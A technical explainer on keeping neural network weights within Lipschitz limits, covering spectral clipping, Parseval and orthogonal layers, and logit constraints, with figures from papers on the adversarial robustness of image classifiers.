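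To save time, FastClip clips only every 100 updates and corrects one singular value per layer each time. In a test on a small network with one convolutional layer, only FastClip, of the methods compared, brought the norm to the target of 1 under all four combinations of kernel size, padding and stride. That is good evidence that it works, but the schedule doesn't guarantee that the norm stays within the limit at every step. The norm can rise between corrections, and correcting one singular value can leave another above the limit.

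### Batch normalisation and dropout

Batch normalisation can undo a projection, so it needs a separate limit. In all three norms, the Lipschitz constant of a batch normalisation layer is the largest value of |γᵢ|/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of channel i and γᵢ is the channel's learned scaling factor. If one channel has γᵢ = 0.8 and sᵢ = 0.2, the constant is at least 4.

Gouk and colleagues use this constant in the same formula. If the largest ratio is 4 and the limit is 1, they divide every γ in the layer by 4, even for channels already within the limit. Clipping would be easy here, because the ratios are the layer's singular values and each can be lowered separately.

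The standard deviations come from a running average over many batches, because estimates from a single batch are too noisy. They change as the earlier layers learn. If a channel's standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.1, its ratio doubles even though γ stays the same, so the program has to check the limit again after every update.

Another option is to limit the convolution and the normalisation together, as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues do by applying their clipping to the combined map. This is less restrictive, because a convolution with norm 4 is harmless if the normalisation after it shrinks every channel by a factor of 4.

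Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, also affects the limit. The original form of dropout multiplies all activations at test time by the probability of keeping them, so a probability of one half halves a ReLU layer's constant when training ends. Gouk and colleagues therefore expect networks with dropout to need a larger λ, but caution that the best value can't be calculated from the dropout rate alone.

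### How Muon turns weight decay into a limit

The methods so far correct the weights after an update of unknown size. If the optimiser controls the size of its updates, a weaker correction can be enough. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, replaces each update with a matrix whose singular values are all about 1 and multiplies it by the learning rate η. The update's spectral norm is then at most η, if Muon's approximation never produces a singular value above 1.

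Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, where λ now stands for the strength of the decay. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so after one step of decay and one Muon update

new norm ≤ (1 − λη) · old norm + η

If the old norm is at most 1/λ, so is the new norm. For example, with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, decay reduces a norm of 10 by 0.02, and the update adds at most 0.02. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) give this derivation in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* and credit Pethick and colleagues with the same observation.

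Unlike with an ordinary penalty, the designer knows the limit before training starts, and it doesn't change when the learning rate does.

Adam offers no comparable guarantee. It keeps the change to each weight near η, but many small changes can add up. If every weight in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix increases by η, the spectral norm of the update is 1,000η.

A limit of 1/λ is only useful if it is small. Decay of 0.1 allows a norm of 10 per layer, so the limit on the product over 28 layers is 10²⁸. A limit of 1 requires λ = 1, and decay that strong shrinks every singular value, including those far below the limit.

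### Capping the large singular values

Newhouse and colleagues designed three maps that act mainly or only on the large singular values. Two of them use the fact that the product WWᵀW has the same singular directions as W, but with each singular value cubed. By combining such products, a program can apply any polynomial with only odd powers to all the singular values at once, without computing them individually, which is slow on graphics processors.

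The *spectral soft cap* applies x − αx³ to every singular value and then x + αx³ to the result. The two steps nearly cancel for small values but not for large ones. The method uses the smallest α that brings the largest singular value an update can produce back to the limit. With a limit of 1, a learning rate of 0.02 and no weight decay, that largest value is 1.02, and α is about 0.081. The map then lowers 1.02 to 1 and changes 0.5 only to 0.4994.

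Newhouse and colleagues prove that the weights never leave the ball if they start inside it and each update has norm at most η. The proof covers Muon but not Adam. The starting condition is needed because the soft cap shrinks singular values too little to be a true projection. With the same α, it would lower a singular value of 1.2 only to about 1.16.

The *spectral hard cap* aims for exact clipping. It computes the smaller of x and a limit c as (c + x − |c − x|)/2, using a matrix version of the sign function to obtain the absolute value. This would guarantee the limit in exact arithmetic, but the method approximates the sign function with a fixed polynomial, and Newhouse and colleagues warn that the errors can build up late in training, when the learning rate approaches zero.

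The *spectral hammer* finds the largest singular value by power iteration and sets it to the limit. For an ordinary matrix, FastClip makes the same correction to one singular value. The hammer leaves the other singular values unchanged, so the matrix can still exceed the limit. With a limit of 1, for example, it turns diag(3, 2) into diag(1, 2), which still has spectral norm 2. Newhouse and colleagues intended it for Adam, whose updates tend to be concentrated in a few directions.

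The table applies each map once to a matrix with singular values 1.02, 1.01 and 0.5, with a limit of 1.

| Map | Singular values afterwards | Does it guarantee the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 1, 0.990, 0.490 | Yes, if the norm is not an underestimate |
| Exact clipping | 1, 1, 0.5 | Yes |
| Soft cap (α = 0.081) | 1, 0.991, 0.499 | Yes, if the weights start within it and updates have norm at most η |
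| Hard cap | about 1, 1, 0.5 | No, because approximation errors can build up |
| Hammer | 1, 1.01, 0.5 | No, because it corrects one value at a time |

Newhouse and colleagues compared the maps on a three-layer CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Muon for 50 epochs. Both caps kept the hidden layers' norms below the target, while the hammer let them exceed it.

The limits in their paper apply to a rescaled spectral norm, which is the ordinary spectral norm divided by √(outputs/inputs). A layer with 256 inputs and 1,024 outputs can have an ordinary spectral norm of 2 and still meet a limit of 1. For square matrices, the two norms are the same.

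### Balls around pretrained weights

All the balls so far are centred on zero. In their 2020 paper on fine-tuning, Gouk and colleagues centre the ball on the pretrained weights W₀ and replace the updated weights W with

W₀ + (W − W₀) / max(1, ‖W − W₀‖/γ)

where γ is the largest distance that the layer may move. With the Frobenius norm, this is an exact Euclidean projection.

Gouk and colleagues also use the largest row sum, applying the formula to each row separately. The result satisfies the constraint but isn't always the nearest point in Euclidean distance. Suppose a row has moved by (3, 1) and its absolute changes may add up to at most 1. Scaling gives (0.75, 0.25), but the nearest point is (1, 0). They chose scaling because the known algorithms for finding the nearest point use sequential steps that graphics processors can't easily run in parallel.

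The best γ can differ from layer to layer, and there are too many combinations to try. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, note that a standard vision transformer has 154 groups of weights, so even two options for each would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. Their method, TPGM, learns the radii instead. It first updates the weights on training data. It then holds them fixed while adjusting the radii to lower the loss on validation data, and projects the weights using the new radii. The layers nearest the input ended up with the smallest radii, which fits the common view that these layers detect general features useful for many tasks.

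Constraining weights to a small ball around their pretrained values preserves whatever sensitivity to its input the pretrained network had. If the pretrained weight matrix W₀ has a spectral norm of 20 and the weights may move by up to 0.5, the new norm can be as high as 20.5.

Tian and colleagues tested TPGM for robustness to distribution shift, which means accuracy on images of a different kind from the training data. Like the clean-accuracy tests of Gouk and colleagues, these experiments don't measure adversarial robustness, because no attacker alters the images. They fine-tuned one network on photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. Average accuracy on these was 39.7% with TPGM, 34.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 28.2% with the earlier row-sum projection. Accuracy on photographs was also higher with TPGM than with ordinary fine-tuning, at 83.6% compared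 with 80.9%. With a different pretrained network, the row-sum projection averaged 36.5% on the other kinds of image, compared with 34.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues describe the row-sum projection as very sensitive to its settings.

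## How are weights kept orthogonal, and what did Parseval networks show?

A square matrix is orthogonal when all its singular values equal 1. It can change an input's direction but not its length. Orthogonality is a stricter constraint than a norm ball, which only caps the singular values. Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, were an early attempt to make image classifiers robust by keeping their weights close to orthogonal.

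### Why aim for exactly 1

A layer whose singular values are all at most 1 cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs, but it can shrink it, and the shrinkage compounds across layers. If each of 28 layers multiplies some direction by 0.9, only about 5% of the signal in that direction remains. Training suffers too, because the gradient passes backwards through the transposed matrices, which have the same singular values and can shrink it as well. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) explain in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* that this can leave a network far less sensitive than its limit allows. Its scores then rise slowly as an image moves away from the boundary between two classes, so its margins stay small. But the margin rule still uses the full limit as the rate at which an attacker can lower those margins.

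Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that, in some networks, every weight matrix can be replaced with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing any output. This is possible if every original matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network's output still changes at the maximum permitted rate almost everywhere.

They also measured the benefit of orthogonal matrices by training small networks, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, to produce the largest possible gap between their average output on real images and on generated ones. The largest achievable gap is fixed, so a larger result means a network came closer to it. For handwritten digits, the gap was 1.36 when they divided each matrix by its spectral norm and 2.16 when they made each matrix orthogonal, with the same activation function in both cases.

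Training seems to push singular values towards 1 even when the constraint allows smaller ones. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report that several layer types constrained only to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 become nearly orthogonal when trained for certified robustness.

Even when the weight matrices are orthogonal, the activation functions between them can shrink signals. For example, ReLU turns (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network uses activations such as ReLU, has weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1, and has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, so it cannot represent even the absolute value of a single number. They replaced ReLU with a function that sorts the activations in small groups. Sorting turns (3, −4) into (−4, 3), which still has length 5.

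Layers with different numbers of inputs and outputs need a looser definition, called semi-orthogonality. If a layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, its weight matrix can preserve the length of every input. If it has fewer outputs, the matrix must map some input directions to zero, and it preserves length only for inputs perpendicular to those directions.

### The Parseval step

Cisse and colleagues considered the exact ways of returning to the set of orthogonal matrices too expensive to use after every update. They started instead from a penalty, β/2 · ‖WᵀW − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. For a square matrix, the penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. After each ordinary update, their program takes one step that lowers it:

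W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The product WWᵀW cubes the singular values, so the update changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²). Values between 0 and 1 rise, values above 1 fall (if β is small), and a value of exactly 1 does not change.

The matrix with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) has singular values of 1.4 and 0.2. Both rows have length 1, but the singular values differ because the rows point in similar directions. One step with β = 0.1 gives rows of about (0.742, 0.523) and (0.523, 0.742), which overlap less, and singular values of about 1.27 and 0.22. After many steps, the matrix approaches the identity, the nearest orthogonal matrix. Cisse and colleagues could not simply fix the length of each row, because that would have left the spectral norm of this matrix at 1.4.

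The experiments used a much smaller β, 0.0003 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.0001 for house numbers. With β = 0.0003, one step only lowers a singular value of 2 to 1.9982. If nothing else changed the matrix, reducing that value to 1.01 would take about 6,100 steps, or nearly 16 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set at the experiments' batch size of 128. The step behaves like a penalty, because the weights settle where its effect balances that of the loss gradient.

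Suppose the loss pushes a singular value up by 0.001 at every update. With β = 0.0003, the value settles at about 1.72, and if all 28 layers settled there, the product bound would be several million. But in the CIFAR experiments, the learning rate fell in stages from 0.1 to 0.0008 while β stayed the same. If the push shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, the value settles at about 1.013 in the last stage, and the product bound over 28 layers is about 1.4.

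This probably reconciles two findings that seem to conflict. Cisse and colleagues plotted the singular values of a trained network and found them tightly concentrated around 1. Anil and colleagues warned that such a small β can leave the weights far from orthogonal, particularly if training stops early, and saw this happen in their experiments on handwritten digits. Parseval training still had a useful regularising effect in those experiments.

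Computing WWᵀW for the whole matrix is slow in wide fully connected layers, so Cisse and colleagues applied the step to a random 30% of the rows each time. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so sampling reduces it to about 9% of the full amount. Each step makes only the sampled rows more orthogonal to one another, but over many updates every pair of rows is sampled together. Convolutional kernels are small enough that the full step adds little time. *Laplacian Networks* (2018) describes a later reimplementation for a smaller network, which used all the rows and therefore applied the constraint more strongly.

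### Convolutions, residual blocks and the last layer

For a convolution, Parseval training applies the step to the flattened kernel. Overlapping patches can make the layer's norm larger than the kernel's, so Cisse and colleagues also divide the output by √(2k + 1) for a one-dimensional convolution of width 2k + 1. By the same argument, the divisor is 3 for a 3-by-3 convolution on images, because each pixel appears in up to nine patches.

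Dividing by 3 keeps the layer's norm at or below 1, but it can greatly shrink the signal. A kernel that copies the central pixel already has a norm of 1, and after the division it passes on only a third of the signal. Li and colleagues point out that this biases training towards convolutions with low Lipschitz constants. A Parseval convolution can therefore have an orthogonal flattened kernel and still lose much of the signal, which orthogonality was supposed to prevent.

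Parseval networks take a weighted average of the two branches of a residual block, with weights that must be non-negative and add up to 1. The set of all such weights is called the simplex. Training adjusts the weights without this constraint, and the program then moves them to the nearest point of the simplex in Euclidean distance. It subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative result to zero, choosing the number so that the final weights add up to 1.

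If an update leaves the mixing weights at (0.9, 0.4), the program subtracts 0.15 from each and gets (0.75, 0.25). If it leaves them at (1.3, 0.1), the program subtracts 0.3 from each, replaces the negative result with 0, and gets (1, 0), which switches the second branch off. This projection is exact, unlike the step for the matrices, and it takes almost no computation because most blocks have only two branches.

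The orthogonality constraint doesn't apply to the last layer, which computes the scores. Cisse and colleagues used ordinary weight decay there to control the network's overall Lipschitz constant, L. Weight decay doesn't set a limit on L in advance, so the method gives no value of L to use in the margin rule. Parseval training therefore had no proof of robustness, and the evidence for it came from testing networks against adversarial attacks.

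### What the experiments found

The main experiments used wide residual networks, which have fewer layers than standard residual networks but more channels in each. They had 28 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 16 for house numbers. Cisse and colleagues compared Parseval networks with ordinary networks of the same size, trained with weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout. For both CIFAR datasets, they also trained versions with one-step adversarial examples replacing half of every batch.

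Cisse and colleagues tested only one attack, the fast gradient sign method. They measured its strength by the signal-to-noise ratio 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), where x is the image and δ is the perturbation. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. At a ratio of 40, the image's Euclidean norm is 100 times the perturbation's. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Dataset and training | Network | Clean | Ratio 50 | Ratio 45 | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
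|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Ordinary | 95.49 | 91.17 | 88.90 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Parseval | 96.08 | 92.51 | 90.05 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 57.27 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 66.41 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
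| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | Ordinary | 79.23 | 67.06 | 62.53 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | Parseval | 80.19 | 73.41 | 67.16 | 58.86 | 39.56 |
| House numbers | Ordinary | 98.38 | 97.04 | 95.18 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
| House numbers | Parseval | 98.13 | 97.86 | 96.19 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval networks did better at every attack strength. At a ratio of 40, the gain was about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy also rose slightly on both datasets.

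Adversarial training protected better than Parseval training against the larger perturbations. At a ratio of 33 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network reached 84.87% accuracy with adversarial training, while the Parseval network reached 69.10% without it. The comparison favours adversarial training somewhat, since those networks were trained on the same kind of attack used to test them.

Combining Parseval training with adversarial training gave mixed results. Cisse and colleagues recommend the combination for strong attacks, but at a ratio of 33 it was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 it was much worse, at 39.56% compared with 51.78%, and fell below the Parseval network trained without adversarial examples. They also write that Parseval networks had higher clean accuracy on every dataset, but their table lists 98.13% on house numbers for the Parseval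 network and 98.38% for the ordinary one. The difference is only about 65 of 26,032 images, and the table doesn't report variation between training runs.

Some of the robustness came from the mixing weights in the residual blocks. Cisse and colleagues also tested networks that kept the orthogonality step but used ordinary sums in those blocks. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 33, without adversarial training, these networks had an accuracy of 61.38% on CIFAR-10 and 32.99% on CIFAR-100, below the ordinary networks on both. Summing two branches can double the difference between two inputs, so near-orthogonal matrices alone did not keep these networks' Lipschitz bounds small.

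There is better evidence that the method preserved signals. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, Cisse and colleagues counted how many dimensions they needed to describe 99% of the variation in each layer's activations. At the fourth layer, they needed about ten of the 2,048 dimensions (0.5%) with weight decay and 56% with Parseval training. The Parseval networks also learned faster, which Cisse and colleagues attribute to better-conditioned weights.

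### How small the attacks were

To compare these results with later ones, we must convert the ratios into changes in pixel value. The fast gradient sign method changes every input value by the same amount, which at a ratio of 40 is 1/100 of the root mean square of the input values. That root mean square depends on the image preprocessing.

For CIFAR, Cisse and colleagues normalised each image by the mean and standard deviation of its colour channels. The normalised values have a typical size of about 1, and one unit corresponds to about 0.25 on the brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the team computed the ratio on these values, a ratio of 40 means a change of about 0.0025, or 0.64/255. Ratios of 50, 45 and 33 would correspond to about 0.2/255, 0.36/255 and 1.4/255.

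The common budget of 8/255 is about 12 times as large as the perturbation at a ratio of 40, and nearly 6 times as large as the strongest perturbation in the table. On the same assumption, a budget of 8/255 corresponds to a ratio of about 18. Most of the CIFAR attacks changed pixels by less than one brightness step of 1/255.

If Cisse and colleagues computed the ratio before normalisation, the changes were about twice as large, at roughly 1.4/255 for a ratio of 40 and 3/255 for a ratio of 33. For the house-number images, they only divided pixel values by 255. The typical value is then about 0.5, so the changes were about 1.3/255 and 2.8/255 at the same ratios. Either way, the experiments showed better resistance to one weak attack with small perturbations, but they provide little evidence about robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255.

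### Björck iteration

Later researchers replaced the single small step with methods that reach the set of orthogonal matrices, or come very close. Anil and colleagues used an algorithm that Björck and Bowie had published in 1971. In its simplest form, it repeats

W ← 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW

which is the Parseval step with β = 0.5. The repetitions converge to the nearest orthogonal matrix. For the example with singular values 1.4 and 0.2, one round gives about 0.73 and 0.30, three rounds give 0.99 and 0.61, and seven rounds bring both within 0.01% of 1. Small singular values take longest, because each round can multiply them by at most 1.5.

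Nonzero singular values of the starting matrix converge to 1 if they are below √3, about 1.73. Programs can ensure this by first dividing the matrix by its spectral norm. With larger values, the formula can fail. It turns a singular value of 2 into −1, which has the right size but reverses the direction, and turns 3 into −9, after which the values grow without bound.

Björck iteration is a projection when it runs after each update and its result replaces the stored weights. Anil and colleagues instead used it as a reparametrisation. They left the stored weights unconstrained, ran the iteration on them in every forward pass, and calculated the gradient through all its rounds. Li and colleagues compared the two arrangements for the scaling projection and found that applying it during the forward pass worked better than applying it after each update.

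To save time, Anil and colleagues ran only two or three rounds per pass during training, then 15 or more at the end to enforce the constraint tightly.

### The Cayley transform

The Cayley transform turns any square matrix B of free parameters into an orthogonal one by a single formula, which makes it a reparametrisation. The program first computes A = B − Bᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses every sign. It then computes

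Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

and uses Q as the weight matrix. The inverse always exists, and Q is orthogonal apart from rounding errors.

For example, if A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Replacing 0.5 with 1 gives 90 degrees, and larger numbers bring the angle closer to 180 degrees without reaching it. The formula cannot produce a matrix that exactly reverses any direction. Luo and colleagues describe an alternative, the matrix exponential, which can produce every rotation but is an infinite series that a program has to cut off somewhere.

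Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, note that multiplying Q by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s makes the missing matrices reachable. But gradient descent cannot choose the signs, because an entry cannot change gradually from 1 to −1. Random signs brought no improvement in their experiments, so leaving those matrices out may matter little in practice.

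For layers with unequal numbers of inputs and outputs, *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) gives a version of the formula that inverts only a square matrix of the smaller size.

### Orthogonal convolutions

Making the flattened kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, as the kernel that copies one pixel and then divides by 3 shows. Trockman and Kolter avoided this problem by using the same Fourier transform that Sedghi and colleagues had used for wrap-around convolutions, then applying the Cayley transform to the small matrix for each frequency. This makes the whole convolution orthogonal.

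Trockman and Kolter's method is considerably slower than an ordinary convolution because it requires n² matrix inversions per layer for an n-by-n image. Its kernel can be as large as the image. The method also doesn't suit layers that skip positions, because these discard information and so have no inverse. Trockman and Kolter replaced skipping with a layer that rearranges neighbouring pixels into extra channels without losing information.

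Li and colleagues' earlier method, BCOP, builds orthogonal convolutions from simple parts. With two channels, the simplest part leaves the first channel in place and shifts the second by one position. Shifting values doesn't change them, so the total length stays the same. BCOP mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices and chains such parts along both axes of the image to build larger kernels. A procedure such as Björck iteration computes the matrices from free parameters, so BCOP is also a reparametrisation.

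Li and colleagues also found that orthogonal convolutions form many disconnected sets, and that gradient descent cannot cross from one set to another, whatever formula is used to construct the convolutions. For 2-by-2 kernels and n channels there are at least 2(n + 1)² of these sets, which is 8,450 for 64 channels. They proved that doubling the number of channels lets a single set represent every convolution that BCOP can build with the original number, though this takes four times as many parameters.

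The software for these methods can contain errors that invalidate the bound. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonium*, collected orthogonal layers in one library and tested each numerically. They found that a published activation function that was supposed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 was missing a factor of 1/√2, so its constant was √2. In a network with 28 such activations, this error would make the product bound too low by a factor of 16,384.

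The Orthogonium library offers five ways to make a matrix orthogonal, including Björck iteration and the Cayley transform. Its main orthogonal convolution extends BCOP to layers that skip positions. On ImageNet, training with it took at most 13% longer than with ordinary convolutions, so the extra computation that led Cisse and colleagues to approximate orthogonality is no longer a strong reason to do so. The library replaces batch normalisation with a layer that subtracts the mean but doesn't rescale. For some methods, its tests allow singular values to differ from 1 by up to 0.005, and an excess of 0.005 in each of 28 layers would raise the product bound from 1 to about 1.15.

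### Moving along the set

LipNeXt, the 2026 network design by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, keeps its matrices orthogonal without free parameters or a correction after each update. An ordinary update moves the weights in a straight line, which takes them out of the set of orthogonal matrices, much as a step along a tangent leaves a circle. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of 0.02 ends 1.0002 from the centre. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation computed from the gradient. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the weights stay in the set.

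Computing that rotation exactly is slow because it requires the matrix exponential. When the update A is small, Hu and colleagues use only the first three terms of the series, I + A + A²/2, and they add more terms for larger updates. Over the range where they use it, the three-term approximation stretches a vector by at most about two parts in ten million, ignoring rounding.

Such errors accumulate over thousands of updates, so at the end of each epoch the program decomposes each matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, and replaces it with UVᵀ. This sets every singular value to 1 and gives the nearest orthogonal matrix in the Frobenius norm. The correction is therefore an exact projection, although the ordinary updates in LipNeXt are neither projections nor reparametrisations.

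LipNeXt also avoids orthogonal convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that, for kernels that are small compared with the image, a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges can preserve all lengths only if its kernel has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix channels.

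These simplifications made much larger networks practical. Hu and colleagues trained a version with a billion parameters on ImageNet in 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs. BRONet, an earlier network with orthogonal convolutions and only 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. A version with two billion parameters had higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than every earlier Lipschitz-constrained network they compared it with.

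## What happens when the outputs are constrained instead of the weights?

There are two ways to constrain a network's outputs. One is to add a layer that projects the scores, or the features the last layer computes them from, onto a fixed set. The other is to move the weights to the nearest point where the outputs meet stated conditions, such as classifying a list of known adversarial examples correctly.

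### Projecting scores and features

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Balls and the simplex are convex. Projecting onto such a set never increases the Euclidean distance between two points. To see why, let u and v be the points and p and q their projections. Since p is the nearest point to u, a small step from p towards q cannot end closer to u, which requires (u − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0. By the same argument, (v − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

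|q − p|² ≤ (v − u)·(q − p)

The right side is at most |v − u| times |q − p|, so |q − p| ≤ |v − u|. A projection layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and doesn't raise the network's product bound.

Projecting the outputs doesn't by itself protect an answer, because it can shrink the margin between the scores as well as the change an attack makes to them. Suppose a network gives an image the scores (6, 2), and an attack changes them to (3, 4). Projecting both onto the ball of radius 1 gives about (0.95, 0.32) and (0.6, 0.8). The distance between them falls from 3.6 to 0.6, but the margin between the original image's two scores falls from 4 to 0.63, and the attack still changes the answer.

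Projecting a network's output scores onto a ball centred on zero or onto the simplex keeps the highest score highest, so adding either projection to a trained network changes none of its answers. Limiting each score to between −1 and 1 is worse because it can create ties, for example by turning (6, 2) into (1, 1).

The simplex projection can also hide gradients. It turns the scores (6, 2) into (1, 0), and does the same to any two scores if the first is at least 1 higher than the second. A small change to the image then has no effect on the projected scores, so their gradient is exactly zero, although a larger change within the budget may still flip the answer.

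Projecting the features can do more, because it changes the last layer's input. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares two ways of reducing an image to a few features. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the directions in which the images vary most, and sparse PCA uses directions with few nonzero weights. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can change a feature by up to ε times the sum of its absolute weights. For weights with Euclidean length 1, that sum is 28 if they are spread evenly over 784 pixels and 4 if they are spread evenly over 16. Small networks trained on the sparse features were more accurate under attack than those trained on ordinary PCA features, and about as accurate on clean images.

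*Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a method that removes the component of an image's scores along the scores of the nearest image from another class, and argues that this lowers the last layer's Lipschitz constant. The effect on the margin, however, depends on the two sets of scores. If the image's scores are (3, 1) and its neighbor's are (1, 3), the removal leaves (2.4, −0.8) and raises the margin from 2 to 3.2. If they are (3, −1) and (−1, 3), it leaves (2.4, 0.8) and lowers the margin from 4 to 1.6.

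### Normalising onto a sphere

Some networks rescale every feature vector to length 1, which projects it onto a sphere. A sphere is the surface of a ball, so it isn't convex, and the proof above doesn't apply. For example, the points (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are about 0.014 apart, but rescaling turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 100 times as far apart.

Normalisation magnifies distances between vectors without limit near the origin, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant only if the vectors stay away from the origin. If every vector has length at least r, the constant is at most 1/r, because normalising is then the same as projecting onto the ball of radius r and dividing by r.

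### Penalising large scores

Researchers often call the scores logits. Logit squeezing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, adds to the loss a penalty on the length of the score vector. The penalty discourages large scores without setting a hard limit.

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, explain why large scores might be harmful. The log-loss keeps falling as the correct score rises above the others, so it has no minimum at finite scores. A network that could reach the minimum would place the scores of two training images from different classes infinitely far apart, which no finite Lipschitz constant allows. Adding a squeezing penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the score vector to the loss puts every score at the minimum between −1/λ and 1/λ. The argument assumes that the network can assign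 any scores to the training images.

Small scores aren't enough, though, as a formula from Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, makes clear. If the scores change roughly in a straight line near an image, the smallest change per pixel that flips the answer is about

margin / (sum of the absolute slopes of the margin)

with one slope for each pixel value. As with the margin rule, shrinking all the scores equally leaves the result the same. Squeezing helps only if training reduces the slopes more than the margin. Shafahi and colleagues observed that adversarial training does this, and they hoped squeezing would imitate it at a fraction of the cost.

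Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues had already tested squeezing and two related methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of randomly paired clean images, while adversarial logit pairing does the same for an image and an adversarial example made from it. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 handwritten digits classified correctly. All the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that can change each pixel by up to 0.3.

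| Training method | Clean | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5 | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

Squeezing and clean logit pairing made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found many separate peaks, so an attack from a single starting point often stopped at a low one. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, stronger attacks reduced the squeezed network's accuracy from 27.0% to 1.7%. Under these attacks, adversarial logit pairing had 10.7% accuracy and adversarial training had 6.7%, but they were unsure whether this small gain was real.

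SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at random nearby points, didn't expose the problem either. It left the squeezed digit network with 54.1% accuracy, while the true figure is at most 5%.

Shafahi and colleagues trained with stronger squeezing and random noise on the images. In their best-known result, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a squeezed network kept 52.3% accuracy against 20 steps of projected gradient descent, compared with 45.8% for an adversarially trained network. With 1,000 steps, the squeezed network fell to 40.9%, and they acknowledged that it was less robust to such attacks than the adversarially trained one. One of their digit networks, with squeezing and noise settings like those of Mosbach and colleagues, scored 72.4% against 40 steps. Mosbach and colleagues' network had scored 70.6% against a similar attack before falling to 5.0%, so this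 one might well have fallen too.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* (2020) defends another method of this kind with three common checks for gradient masking. The checks are that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, that attacks with access to the network beat attacks without it, and that larger perturbation budgets cause more errors. The squeezed CIFAR-10 network of Shafahi and colleagues passed the same checks, yet its accuracy still fell by 11 points when the attack took more steps, so passing them is weak evidence against gradient masking.

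### Bounding scores with a formula

A designer can also limit the scores by passing them through a bounded function such as tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. Kanai and colleagues found that tanh keeps the scores small but doesn't make the network robust, because training keeps enlarging the inputs to tanh, and the layers that produce them can be as steep as before.

Kanai and colleagues replaced tanh with a function that peaks at about 1.2 for an input of 2.4 and then falls back towards 1, with a mirror image for negative inputs. Pushing inputs beyond 2.4 in either direction therefore no longer helps reduce the training loss. In an 18-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy against Square Attack at 8/255 rose from 0.3% to 31.7%. They take this as evidence that the gain isn't only gradient masking, since Square Attack uses no gradients. But they didn't try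 thousands of restarts, and the experience with SPSA shows that an attack without exact gradients can miss many adversarial examples.

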